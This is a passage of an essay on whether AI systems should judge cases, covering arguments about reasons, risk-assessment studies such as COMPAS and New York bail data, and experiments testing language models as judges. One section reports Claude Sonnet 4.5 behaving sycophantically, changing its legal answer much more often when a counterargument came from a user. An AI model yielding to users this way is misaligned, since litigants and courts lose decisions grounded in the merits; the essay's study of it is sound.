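His sharp contrast between causes and reasons is also open to question. According to Metapsychology's review of *Rationality in Action*, Searle held that explaining someone's action by reasons must also explain it causally. If the judge was lenient because the driver is his mother's only carer, that fact is her reason, and it also affected what she did. A program might contain an internal state that represents the fact that he is a carer and shortens the sentence. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggest that such states are possible, since replacing "spider" with "ant" inside a model changed its answer.

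Afrouzi could answer that the program would be lenient only because past judges were lenient to carers. But judges follow past decisions too, and Afrouzi counts precedent as a proper basis for a ruling. A judge treats an earlier ruling as something she ought to follow, while a lawyer betting with a colleague on the outcome of a case treats it as evidence of what the court will do. Afrouzi has to show that a program can only use past rulings as the lawyer does.

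Afrouzi tries to show this by arguing that such systems only predict. A program that moderates social media, for example, flags the posts that it predicts a human moderator would flag. He cites an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) that compared two ways of training programs for such tasks. In his hate speech example, some people would say whether a post contains hate speech, and others whether it breaks a rule against hate speech. People tend to be more lenient when asked about the rule, so a program trained on the first set of answers flags some posts that people wouldn't treat as violations. For Afrouzi, a program trained on the second set is still only better at predicting what people will say.

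Many programs don't work like this. A chess program can learn by playing against itself to choose moves that tend to win, whatever people think of them. Sentencing has no equivalent of checkmate, so this counterexample may not help an AI judge much. Hand-written rules are a bigger problem for Afrouzi's argument. A benefits program that refuses a claim because the claimant's income is above the legal limit does refuse it on that basis. If a human who applies the limit mechanically meets his standard, the program seems to meet it too.

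Afrouzi nevertheless says that his argument counts against payment orders that judges copy from software. The argument probably doesn't apply if the software only follows written rules. It is strongest against systems trained to imitate human rulings, which the monster resembles.

### Juries, traffic lights and the reasonable person

Afrouzi admits that juries are a harder case for his argument, because they give no reasons for their verdicts and jurors may vote the same way for different reasons. He suggests that each juror still has reasons, though secret ones, or that juries only settle facts, for which correlations are good enough. The second suggestion would let a computer serve as a juror, which he says may not be terrible. If neither suggestion works, he is willing to limit his argument to trials without juries.

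Traffic lights and breathalysers also seem to impose demands on people, though they have no reasons. Afrouzi answers that the demand to stop at a red light comes from the law, which merely refers to the light. But a legislature could likewise pass a law requiring every careless driver to serve whatever term the program prints, and that demand would also come from the law.

To answer this argument, he would need to say which devices the law may properly rely on. A breathalyser measures alcohol, which makes people drive worse. A traffic light settles who goes first, and often the order matters little as long as it is settled. A program that predicts what a judge would have said neither measures the harm done to the cyclist nor settles a question on which any answer would do.

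Sometimes, though, a court has to determine what people would say. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, an American court had to decide how people would reasonably interpret a television advertisement that showed a fighter jet among the prizes for Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have understood it as an offer. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, points out that the judge had little to rely on besides her own intuition.

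Arbel tested whether language models could supply better evidence. He repeated three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, replacing the human answers with roughly 10,000 simulated judgements from models. Each judgement came from a separate session, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The models reproduced several patterns that contradict legal textbooks. For example, when judging whether someone had been careless, the models, like the human subjects, gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits. The models were better at finding which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

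Arbel wants judges to use such results as a reference point, much as they use a dictionary, and to justify any departure from them. Afrouzi should have no objection, because the model would provide a fact about ordinary people, as a breathalyser provides a fact about a driver, and the judge would still have to explain why that fact should decide the case.

### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

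The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a very different test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). According to Afrouzi, he argued that once AI judges write persuasive legal arguments, there will be little reason to prefer human judges for the great majority of legal questions, including those that reach the Supreme Court. Volokh asked only that the program "articulate reasons supporting the decision", and deliberately did not ask it to explain how it reached its result.

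Volokh's test resembles what happens on appeal, where judges mostly work from the written opinion and can't observe how the trial judge actually reasoned. But people care about more than the opinion. If a judge took a bribe and then wrote an impeccable opinion, the losing side would still want a new trial, and would be right to. Volokh's supporters could reply that a bribe is dangerous because the judge would have ruled the same way however strong the other side's case was. A program that nobody can bribe may not have that fault, though it could have others that don't show in its opinions.

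Afrouzi has a better argument about hard cases, in which a good lawyer could defend several different results. He says that no result is the right one in advance, so whether the court's decision is right depends partly on how the court reached it. A court that decides by correlations and adds reasons afterwards therefore has a weaker defence than a court that decides by reasons, even if the added reasons are good.

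A process can sometimes make a result acceptable without reasons, as a coin toss does before a football match. But few people would accept a coin toss between a fine and two months in jail, even if a judge could defend either sentence. Both the stakes and the alternative seem to matter. Supporters say AI judges would clear backlogs. Afrouzi answers that backlogs come from underfunding, which is a political choice, so nobody has to choose between delay and machines. He accepts that the hard question is how much people are willing to give up to have reasons. A claimant who waits two years for a properly reasoned ruling is already giving up time for them.

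He also considers a compromise, in which courts would accept only AI rulings whose reasons hold up when someone examines the case afresh. He thinks this would make the program redundant, because a human judge would have to decide every case again.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Volokh's supporters can also question whether human judges give the real basis for their decisions in their opinions. A study by Danziger and colleagues (2011) linked judges' harsher decisions to hunger, although critics dispute the finding and Afrouzi doesn't rely on it. If the effect is real, some people have lost their cases partly because the judge was hungry, and probably no judge recorded that as a reason.

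Arbel cites Simpson and colleagues (2020), who found that people judging someone else's harmful actions relied more on what they thought they would have done themselves than on the legal standard of a reasonably prudent person. A juror who does this could sincerely but mistakenly say that she applied the legal standard.

Afrouzi replies that this objection proves too much. If human judges also decide without reasons, that is a problem for human courts, but it does not make AI judges any better. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that one system's failings excuse another's. It is less effective when a court has to choose between the two, because the court will want to know which system's decisions come with misstated reasons more often, and how serious the misstatements are.

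Misstating one's reasons is also a matter of degree. A judge who adds a week to the driver's sentence because she is hungry may still have based most of the sentence on the cyclist's injuries, as her opinion says. A program's decision could likewise depend mostly on the factors cited in its explanation.

### Testing a program's stated reasons

When a language model drafts a judgment, a court can ask whether the draft's reasons are good and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the result. Reading the draft answers only the first question, because a model can learn to write a standard legal reason whether or not that reason affected the result.

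Researchers can test faithfulness by changing one fact at a time. Suppose a model recommends a fine for the careless driver and writes that it was lenient because he is his mother's only carer. The researchers delete every mention of the mother and run the case again. If the recommendation stays the same, her need for care probably didn't produce the fine. They can then restore those mentions and change only the driver's postcode. If the fine becomes a month in jail and the new draft never mentions the postcode, the stated reasons leave out something important.

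They would have to repeat this with many files, and run each one several times, because random draws can also change the answer. Deleting a fact may also have little effect if other facts in the file would have led to the same result. The model can start every session with no memory of the last one, whereas a human judge who saw the driver's file twice would remember the first version and try to be consistent. In this respect it is easier to find out what a program's decisions depend on than what a judge's do, which weakens Afrouzi's claim that we are certain about the basis of the machine's decisions and can only suspect the worst of the judge's.

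Someone who agrees with Volokh should also care about these tests, because courts and lawyers use opinions to predict the outcomes of later cases. If the opinions describe leniency for carers but the program is actually responding to postcodes, lawyers will give their clients bad advice, and an appeal court that corrects the stated reasoning will leave the program's fault uncorrected.

A program that passed the test would still not satisfy Afrouzi. Its prison sentences would depend on the right facts, which would address a defendant's suspicion that he was jailed because of his postcode. But he could still object that nobody had concluded that he ought to go to jail.

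### Someone who could stand in the defendant's place

The complaint that nobody decided may have less to do with reasons than with who is judging. Afrouzi lists the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson among those who would object to AI judges even if the AI's decisions were indistinguishable from human ones. In a 2019 article, they argued for "role-reversible" judgement, in which the person who judges could also have been the one on trial. Unlike the program, the judge who jails the careless driver also drives, and she could one day injure a cyclist and face the same charge.

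This objection doesn't depend on whether the program understands what jail is like, because someone who could never be jailed might still understand it perfectly.

Role reversal could matter for a practical reason, because people tend to be more careful with rules that may be used against them. But this protection varies among human judges. A judge with a good pension is unlikely ever to claim the benefit she is ruling on, and no adult judge will be tried as a 14-year-old. Legislators who approve a sentencing program, however, may well drive, so they could be sentenced under it for a driving offence.

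Being judged by a person could also matter as a form of equality, because a defendant may find it easier to accept punishment from someone who is subject to the same law than from a system that is not. Comparing the sentences given by judges and by automated systems could not show that he is wrong to mind being sentenced by a system, though he may mind much less about a parking fine than about prison.

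The legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen went further and argued that only members of a community are capable of judging its members. Afrouzi replies that judges in colonial courts came from outside the communities they ruled on and were still able to judge. This is a fair reply to a claim about ability, but many of the people who came before those courts denied that the judges had any right to judge them, and better-reasoned opinions would not have changed their minds.

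## How accurate human and computed decisions are

A defendant who minds being sentenced by a machine may still want to know whether it would make fewer mistakes than a judge. Researchers have been comparing how well people and formulas make predictions, such as whether someone will return for trial, since before courts used computers.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison between human and computed predictions famous in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a parole board has a file with a prisoner's age, record and ratings from an interviewer. A psychologist can read the file and judge whether he will break his parole, or a clerk can enter the same facts into a formula that gives a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and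 Meehl, 1996) calls the first method clinical and the second mechanical. The methods differ in how they combine information, regardless of who gathered it, so a formula can include an interviewer's impression of the prisoner's hostility, rated from 1 to 5.

Meehl's book covered between 16 and 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with clinicians' predictions, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good or better. Nearly half a century later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6–16%. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. Experience did little to improve clinicians'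 performance relative to the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews. The interview finding gives some reason to doubt judges who believe they can assess a defendant's risk by watching him in court.

Formulas have some advantages over human judgement. A formula always gives the same answer for the same file. Its weights come from the outcomes of earlier cases, whereas a psychologist may never learn what happened to most of the people she assessed.

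Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. A professor goes to the cinema nearly every week, so a formula gives a probability of 0.9 that he will go tonight. But he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast that won't fit into a cinema seat. The formula wouldn't include broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data. A person who hears about the cast knows at once that the prediction is wrong.

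The example supports the claim by Weizenbaum's defenders that people can notice when a rule doesn't fit a particular case. But people also see exceptions where there are none. When a prediction is simply yes or no, each override either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so overriding improves accuracy only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the formula is right 80% of the time overall, the person overriding it has to pick out a group of cases in which it is usually wrong. A hip cast identifies such a group, but a feeling that the professor looked tired probably doesn't.

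In some of the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, the clinicians had information that the formula lacked. If they had been good at spotting exceptions to the formula, they should have beaten it more often than they did. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, concludes that his early reading of the evidence has stood up well.

### Bail decisions in New York

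Bail suits this kind of comparison because the judge's decision is supposed to depend on a prediction. In New York City, judges decide whether to detain people by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on the city's cases from 2008 to 2013, with more than 750,000 defendants who faced a release decision. They gave it only information that the judge had at the hearing. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each a short series of questions about the case, adding each new tree to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

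The researchers had to deal with a problem in comparing the algorithm with the judges, which they called selective labels. A court finds out whether a defendant would return only if a judge releases him. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing a man whose file looks harmless, but a judge jailed him because he shouted in court that he was leaving the country. If the researchers assume that he would have behaved like released men with similar files, they may count the algorithm's mistake as a correct decision.

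The researchers dealt with this problem mainly by comparing judges who see similar defendants but differ in leniency. In an invented example, a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss their court dates. A stricter judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800, of whom 112 miss theirs. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest. If 45 of those 100 missed their dates, only 90 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 112 of the stricter judge's 800. Adding the algorithm's choices to the lenient judge's therefore does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only people whom a judge released, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

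The method requires the judges to have seen similar cases, which is plausible if the court assigns cases by rota. Researchers can use it to check what would have happened if a lenient judge had jailed more people, but not what would have happened if she had released the people she jailed.

In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and they checked how much the results would change if those estimates were wrong. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. The simulated gains assume that a court follows the algorithm, rather than giving judges a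 score and letting them decide.

A judge could object that she wasn't trying to minimise missed court dates and, for example, released some risky defendants because they had small children. Ashesh Rambachan, who worked on the 2024 report on New York, has tried to distinguish mistaken predictions from unusual priorities. He asks whether a judge's choices would make sense if her predictions were accurate and she held some consistent view of how bad each kind of error is. He estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a lower limit, the true share could be much higher, but it is also possible that most judges make no such mistakes. A city might therefore gain much more from replacing the judges who predict worst than from replacing those who predict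 best.

### COMPAS and the crowd

The evidence on COMPAS, a commercial risk score, looks less favourable to computers. By 2018 a state supreme court had allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing, in *State v. Loomis*. That year, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people recruited online and paid a few dollars.

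Dressel and Farid compared people's predictions of reoffending with those of COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, for 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose later arrests were known. They wrote a short description of each defendant from seven facts, including age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. Twenty people read each description and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, learning after each answer whether they were right. COMPAS was correct for 65.2% of the defendants, and the majority view of each group of 20 was correct for 67.0%. A typical individual did slightly worse than COMPAS. A formula that used only age and number of earlier convictions matched COMPAS's accuracy.

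According to *Psychological AI*, an article on designing simpler algorithms, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid workers with little or no experience of the task. The article cites Dressel and Farid's finding in a discussion of missed court dates, but they tested predictions of reoffending, so the finding doesn't directly show whether COMPAS can predict who will return for trial.

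The conclusion is also too strong for predictions of reoffending. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But when it changed the conditions and used three additional datasets of defendants, the algorithms were more accurate than people in all three. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right. Algorithms also did better than people when both had a fuller description of the defendant.

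Feedback matters because people learn from it how common reoffending is. Someone who starts by predicting that every burglar will reoffend learns to predict it less often after 20 corrections. A judge at a bail hearing may not find out for months what the defendant did, if she finds out at all, so the conditions without feedback are closer to a courtroom. None of the participants in either experiment was a judge, though, so the two studies don't show how judges would have done with the same descriptions.

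*Psychological AI* recommends very simple formulas, for which a statistical procedure picks a few facts, finds their weights and rounds the weights to whole numbers. Rounding makes a formula fit the old cases slightly less well, but the formula can predict new cases better because it fits fewer of the chance patterns in the old ones. A judge could work out the result in her head, and a defendant could check it. Where such a formula is as accurate as COMPAS, a court has little reason to buy a score that nobody outside the company can inspect.

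### Where values enter

An accurate probability still doesn't tell a court whom to detain. Let p be the chance that a defendant will reoffend, a the cost of detaining someone harmless and b the cost of releasing someone who reoffends. By the same reasoning as for missed trials, detaining him costs less on average when

p > a / (a + b)

The cut-off is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.2 if releasing a reoffender is four times as bad.

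A court with a cut-off of 0.2 accepts four needless detentions to prevent one offence, because four of every five defendants with that score would have harmed nobody. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. He was writing about convictions, but a court that applied his ratio to detention would set a to ten times b. This would raise the cut-off to about 0.91, and the court would detain hardly anyone.

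Data on p cannot settle a and b. Even a study of 10 million defendants would not show how many months of innocent people's freedom a prevented burglary is worth. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to make normative judgements about bail, sentencing and probation.

The percentage of correct predictions also involves a value judgement, though a less visible one, because it counts both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend. One program wrongly flags 100 harmless people and misses 150 reoffenders, which makes it 75% accurate. Another flags 250 harmless people and misses 100 reoffenders, which makes it 65% accurate. If missing a reoffender is four times as bad as flagging a harmless person, the less accurate program is better, because its weighted errors total 650 and those of the first total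 700. Dressel and Farid's comparison of COMPAS with the crowd weighted the two errors equally, which few people who run a court would accept without discussion.

### Error rates by race

The best-known dispute about COMPAS is over its errors for Black and white defendants. In *Machine Bias* (2016), journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with their later records. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, about 45% had received a medium or high score, against about 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite error favoured white defendants, since about 48% of white reoffenders had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

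Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a score indicated much the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct, and simple arithmetic shows how that is possible. In an invented example, 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend, and a program identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

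| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Rated high risk but harmless | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk defendants who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless defendants rated high risk | 40% | 17% |

A high rating means the same in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let r be the proportion of a group that reoffends, v the share of high-risk defendants who do so, and t the share of reoffenders whom the program rates high risk. The share of harmless defendants rated high risk is then

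r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × t

Suppose the outcome a program predicts is more common in one group than in another. If people rated high risk are equally likely to have that outcome in both groups, and the program rates the same share of people who have it as high risk in each group, then its false alarm rates must differ between the groups. The only exceptions are a program that makes no false alarms and one that rates nobody high risk.

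ProPublica measured how often harmless defendants were wrongly rated high-risk, and Northpointe measured whether a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in each group. Harmless defendants have good reason to care about the first, and judges about the second. A court could equalize the rate of these errors by setting a higher cut-off for one group, but it would then detain one of two people with the same chance of reoffending because of the group he belongs to. More accurate statistics would not settle which standard to use, because the choice depends on what equal treatment requires.

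Another weakness, which affects both sides, is that the figures record arrests, since nobody has a list of all the crimes people commit. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, people who live there are more likely to be caught for the same conduct, and a program trained on arrests will treat them as riskier. Differences in policing may therefore explain part of the difference in r.

A court that replaced COMPAS with human predictions would still have most of the racial disparity in wrong predictions, and would find it harder to measure. Dressel and Farid's participants, who were not told anyone's race, wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The gap was somewhat wider for COMPAS, at 40% and 25% of the same defendants. The participants relied on facts such as earlier convictions, which were distributed unevenly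 between the two groups.

### Gambling and forecasting

Risk scores predict one outcome from a fixed list of facts. Language models can make a much wider range of decisions, and some of the clearest comparisons with human decisions come from games in which the experimenter knows the best strategy.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 360 people with five models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) on three psychological tests. In one, players repeatedly draw from four decks of cards. Two decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run, and players have to discover this from their wins and losses. All five models did better than the people and learned faster.

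In another test, players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. People bet cautiously when the split was six to four and much more boldly when it was nine to one. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of what they had whatever the split, and earned the highest scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet cautiously and did worse than the people.

The game is scored on average winnings, so betting heavily on the likelier colour raises the score. Someone gambling with her rent would be sensible to bet less at six to four, even though her average winnings would fall. Li and colleagues warn against treating the models as substitutes for human judgement because the models reach their choices so differently from people. That difference matters even when the model wins the coin game, because the bet with the highest average winnings may not be the sensible one for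 a particular person.

Forecasting tournaments are a more realistic test, since nobody knows the outcomes when the entrants make their predictions. On the website Metaculus, people and programs give probabilities for dozens of events in politics, economics and other fields, and the site scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In its summer 2025 cup, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that an AI system had won one of the seasonal cups.

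A single cup has fairly few questions, so luck plays some part in who comes first. Even so, forecasters in these tournaments are a stronger comparison group than Dressel and Farid's online workers. The tournaments also avoid the problem of selective labels, because a forecast about an election doesn't stop the election from taking place. Bail courts do face this problem, because detaining a defendant prevents anyone from observing what the defendant would have done if released. In sentencing, no later event would show whether the sentence was right.

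### Language models as appeal judges

Without such an event, researchers need some other standard for a legal decision. *Judge AI* (2025), by the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, used the decisions of real judges. Posner and Saran repeated an earlier experiment, this time with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the original experiment, 31 American federal judges decided an appeal in an invented war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and changing its instructions did not make it decide like the judges.

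The experiment measured a difference between GPT-4o and the judges, but which did better depends on one's view of good judging. GPT-4o failed if the standard is what experienced judges would do, while the judges' decisions are harder to justify if the standard is what the law requires, because the defendant's likeable character had no bearing on the legal issue. One could also think that the judges were right to soften a harsh rule for a person who deserved it.

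Posner and Saran's later *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. They report that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges given the same problem did so only about half the time. This is impressive evidence of legal consistency on a problem that its designers believed had a correct answer.

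Newer models did badly in a test much closer to ordinary judicial work. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must pass a multiple-choice test and write a judgment in two hours. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model, in the 2025 examination. The models could search statutes and earlier rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

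GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70% on the multiple-choice test. Claude answered only 30 of the 50 questions, 20 of them correctly, before time ran out, mainly because of limits on how often the researchers could call the model. All three scored below the pass mark of 50 out of 100 on the written judgment. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the judgments using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis.

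| Author of the judgment | Points from the examiners | Points from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners gave every model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, because the models had cited articles that didn't exist or applied real ones to the wrong points. GPT-4o gave each model 28 out of 30 on the same criterion. The judgments were much stronger in their prose than in their law. According to Karp and colleagues, they at first seemed legally sound even to the examiners, who found the faults only on closer reading. Weizenbaum saw the same danger in ELIZA, though here the users were a panel of experts.

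The same models were very good at the formal side of a case. On 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 98.6% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had notified the other side. Most of these tasks require finding a fact and applying a fixed rule, so a court could check the results easily and save time. The models failed when they had to decide which rule applied to a set of facts and explain why.

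The written test is limited evidence, since each model wrote only one judgment about one case. The models took it after the human candidates had finished, so the examiners presumably knew they were marking a computer's work. The published account of their comments contradicts itself on how many adjudicators the case needed. In it, the examiners criticise Claude for naming one instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one. All three models date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones, whose performance on this test is unknown.

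### Irrelevant facts and clever advocates

Researchers can also test a model without knowing the right answer, by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. For *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), Harašta, Vašina and colleagues wrote a Czech divorce case and asked four small or inexpensive models how the parents should divide their time with the children. Some versions named the parents Adam and Eve, and others called them Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers then added a problem, such as heavy drinking or violence, attributed it to one parent or the other, and ran each combination 20 times.

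When Adam had repeatedly hurt his wife, GPT-5 nano proposed that he have the children for an average of about 2% of the time. When Eve had repeatedly hurt her husband, her average was 22%. These two averages don't show on their own that the model excuses violent mothers, because the gap reversed with neutral labels. Parent1, who is in Adam's position, averaged 15%, and Parent2 averaged 5%. The answers for Eve also varied enormously from one run to the next. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't claim to have found a cause. For a parent who relied on one answer from this model, its inconsistency would be a greater risk than any steady preference for mothers.

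In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (first released in April 2026 and since expanded), Suttle and Lillis tested newer and larger models on harder questions. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Another 20 model set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted as judges.

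A good judge has to be open to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. Since each advocate argued randomly chosen sides, a judge who ignored the quality of the advocacy should have let each one win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ cases, the judge's persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

An advocate who wins 75 cases out of 100 has a value of 0.25, and one who wins them all has a value of 0.5. The stronger advocate's average win rate across the pairs was between 58% and 71%, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

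Low persuadability isn't always a good sign, because a judge who can't tell strong arguments from weak ones will also let both advocates win equally often. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability, but when Suttle and Lillis gave it an argument only for the side opposite its original answer, it changed its answer in 82% of trials. GPT-5.1 did so in fewer than 20%, so its resistance to persuasion seems to reflect its own judgement more than GPT-5 nano's does.

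Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments, which has no legal significance, also changed many results. Some changes would have happened anyway, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Suttle and Lillis recorded how often each model gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments, which allows a rough estimate of how often two identical runs would disagree.

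| Judge | Results that changed when the order was swapped | Disagreement to expect between identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the parties' papers has a significant effect beyond ordinary instability. This is convincing for Claude and GPT-5 nano, but Gemini's changes may be due to chance. The comparison is rough, since models might be less stable when weighing two opposing arguments. The losing party may not care much whether she lost because of the order of the papers or because of a random draw.

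Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget also changed its answer more often when a counterargument came from a user. It did so in 11% of trials when it was simply given the argument, and in 55% when the researchers presented the same argument as a user's reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models can pick up when developers train them to be helpful. A court could avoid the problem by always presenting both sides and never letting one party argue with the model alone, much as it would with a human judge.

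Agreement with the real courts doesn't help much in ranking the models, because senior judges had split on these cases and a model that favoured the losing party usually agreed with at least one of them. When its advocates hadn't seen the original arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured one side in 13 of the 15 appeals. That side had actually won in only six of those 13, which would be a terrible record on easy cases.

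Nobody gave human judges the same 15 appeals and arguments, so it's impossible to say whether 58% or 71% is high. Litigants pay a great deal for good advocates, presumably because they expect judges to be persuadable too. Researchers could get a human figure by running the experiment with retired appeal judges.

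## Who answers for a computer's decision

When a clever advocate sways a judge, the losing party still knows whose decision to appeal against. In 1972, Weizenbaum argued that large computer systems could leave people with nobody to hold responsible. He wrote that policy-makers had given up their decisions to a technology they didn't understand, and that "responsibility has altogether evaporated". His 1976 book covers the cause in a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs".

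### How a program's rules get lost

Weizenbaum was thinking of the very large programs that governments and armies relied on, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers wrote them over many years, and most of the original programmers had usually left by the time anyone used them. When such a program went wrong, somebody added a patch, a piece of code to deal with that particular failure.

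Suppose a benefits agency has a program of this kind. One programmer adds an exception for claimants whose employers pay them late. Her successor adds another for people who move house in the middle of a month. A third programmer finds that the two exceptions clash and writes a patch for people who fall under both. Each change is small and sensible. But if there are 40 exceptions, and each may or may not apply to a claimant, they can combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about a trillion. If a seasonal worker who has moved house asks what rule determined her payment, the staff may be able to find out only by running the program again.

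Weizenbaum thought that organisations were therefore making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that they couldn't safely change those rules, because any substantial alteration may stop the whole system from working. The staff then have little choice but to treat the output as an authority. Weizenbaum's father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree with him. He thought the Pentagon's systems had, in a real sense, no authors to disagree with.

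*The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum as saying that even huge systems can be understood if they are models of "very robust theories". In 1972 he had contrasted patchwork programs with those based on explicit theories, such as DENDRAL in chemistry and Mathlab in applied mathematics.

Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, added that a program is incomprehensible only to particular people for particular purposes. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg was especially concerned about systems whose users can't see how the program relates to the problem they believe it is solving. They must either redo the computer's work or accept its answer on trust.

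Weizenbaum can't have meant literally that nobody was responsible. Later in the same article, he wrote that computer scientists are responsible for their actions like everyone else, and he called "if I don't do it, someone else will" a thoroughly immoral position. Buchanan took the book to be claiming that decision makers don't feel responsible for what computers decide. An official may still be responsible without feeling so. A separate problem is that outsiders may find it hard to discover which official is responsible.

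### Computers and the bombing of Cambodia

Weizenbaum's book illustrates the danger with an episode from the Vietnam War. When President Nixon decided to bomb Cambodia and hide it from Congress, Weizenbaum wrote, the Pentagon "fixed" its computers to turn genuine reports of air strikes into false ones. Senior officials with access to the secret reports believed them because they had come from a computer.

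The deception about the bombing of Cambodia did happen. According to TIME's *The World*, witnesses told a Senate committee in 1973 that B-52 bombers had flown 3,630 unreported missions over Cambodia in 14 months. A November 1969 memorandum, which Defense Secretary Melvin Laird initialled, recommended bombing other targets in South Vietnam and Laos at the same time to provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries".

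But people falsified the reports of the raids before any computer in Washington received them. Hal Knight, a former Air Force major who had supervised a radar crew in South Vietnam, testified that he burned the records of the real targets after each raid and reported false ones. Computers then stored the false reports and passed them on to officials who didn't know about the deception. Weizenbaum was right that those officials were misled, but they might have believed a typed report just as readily, and the men who planned the deception understood it.

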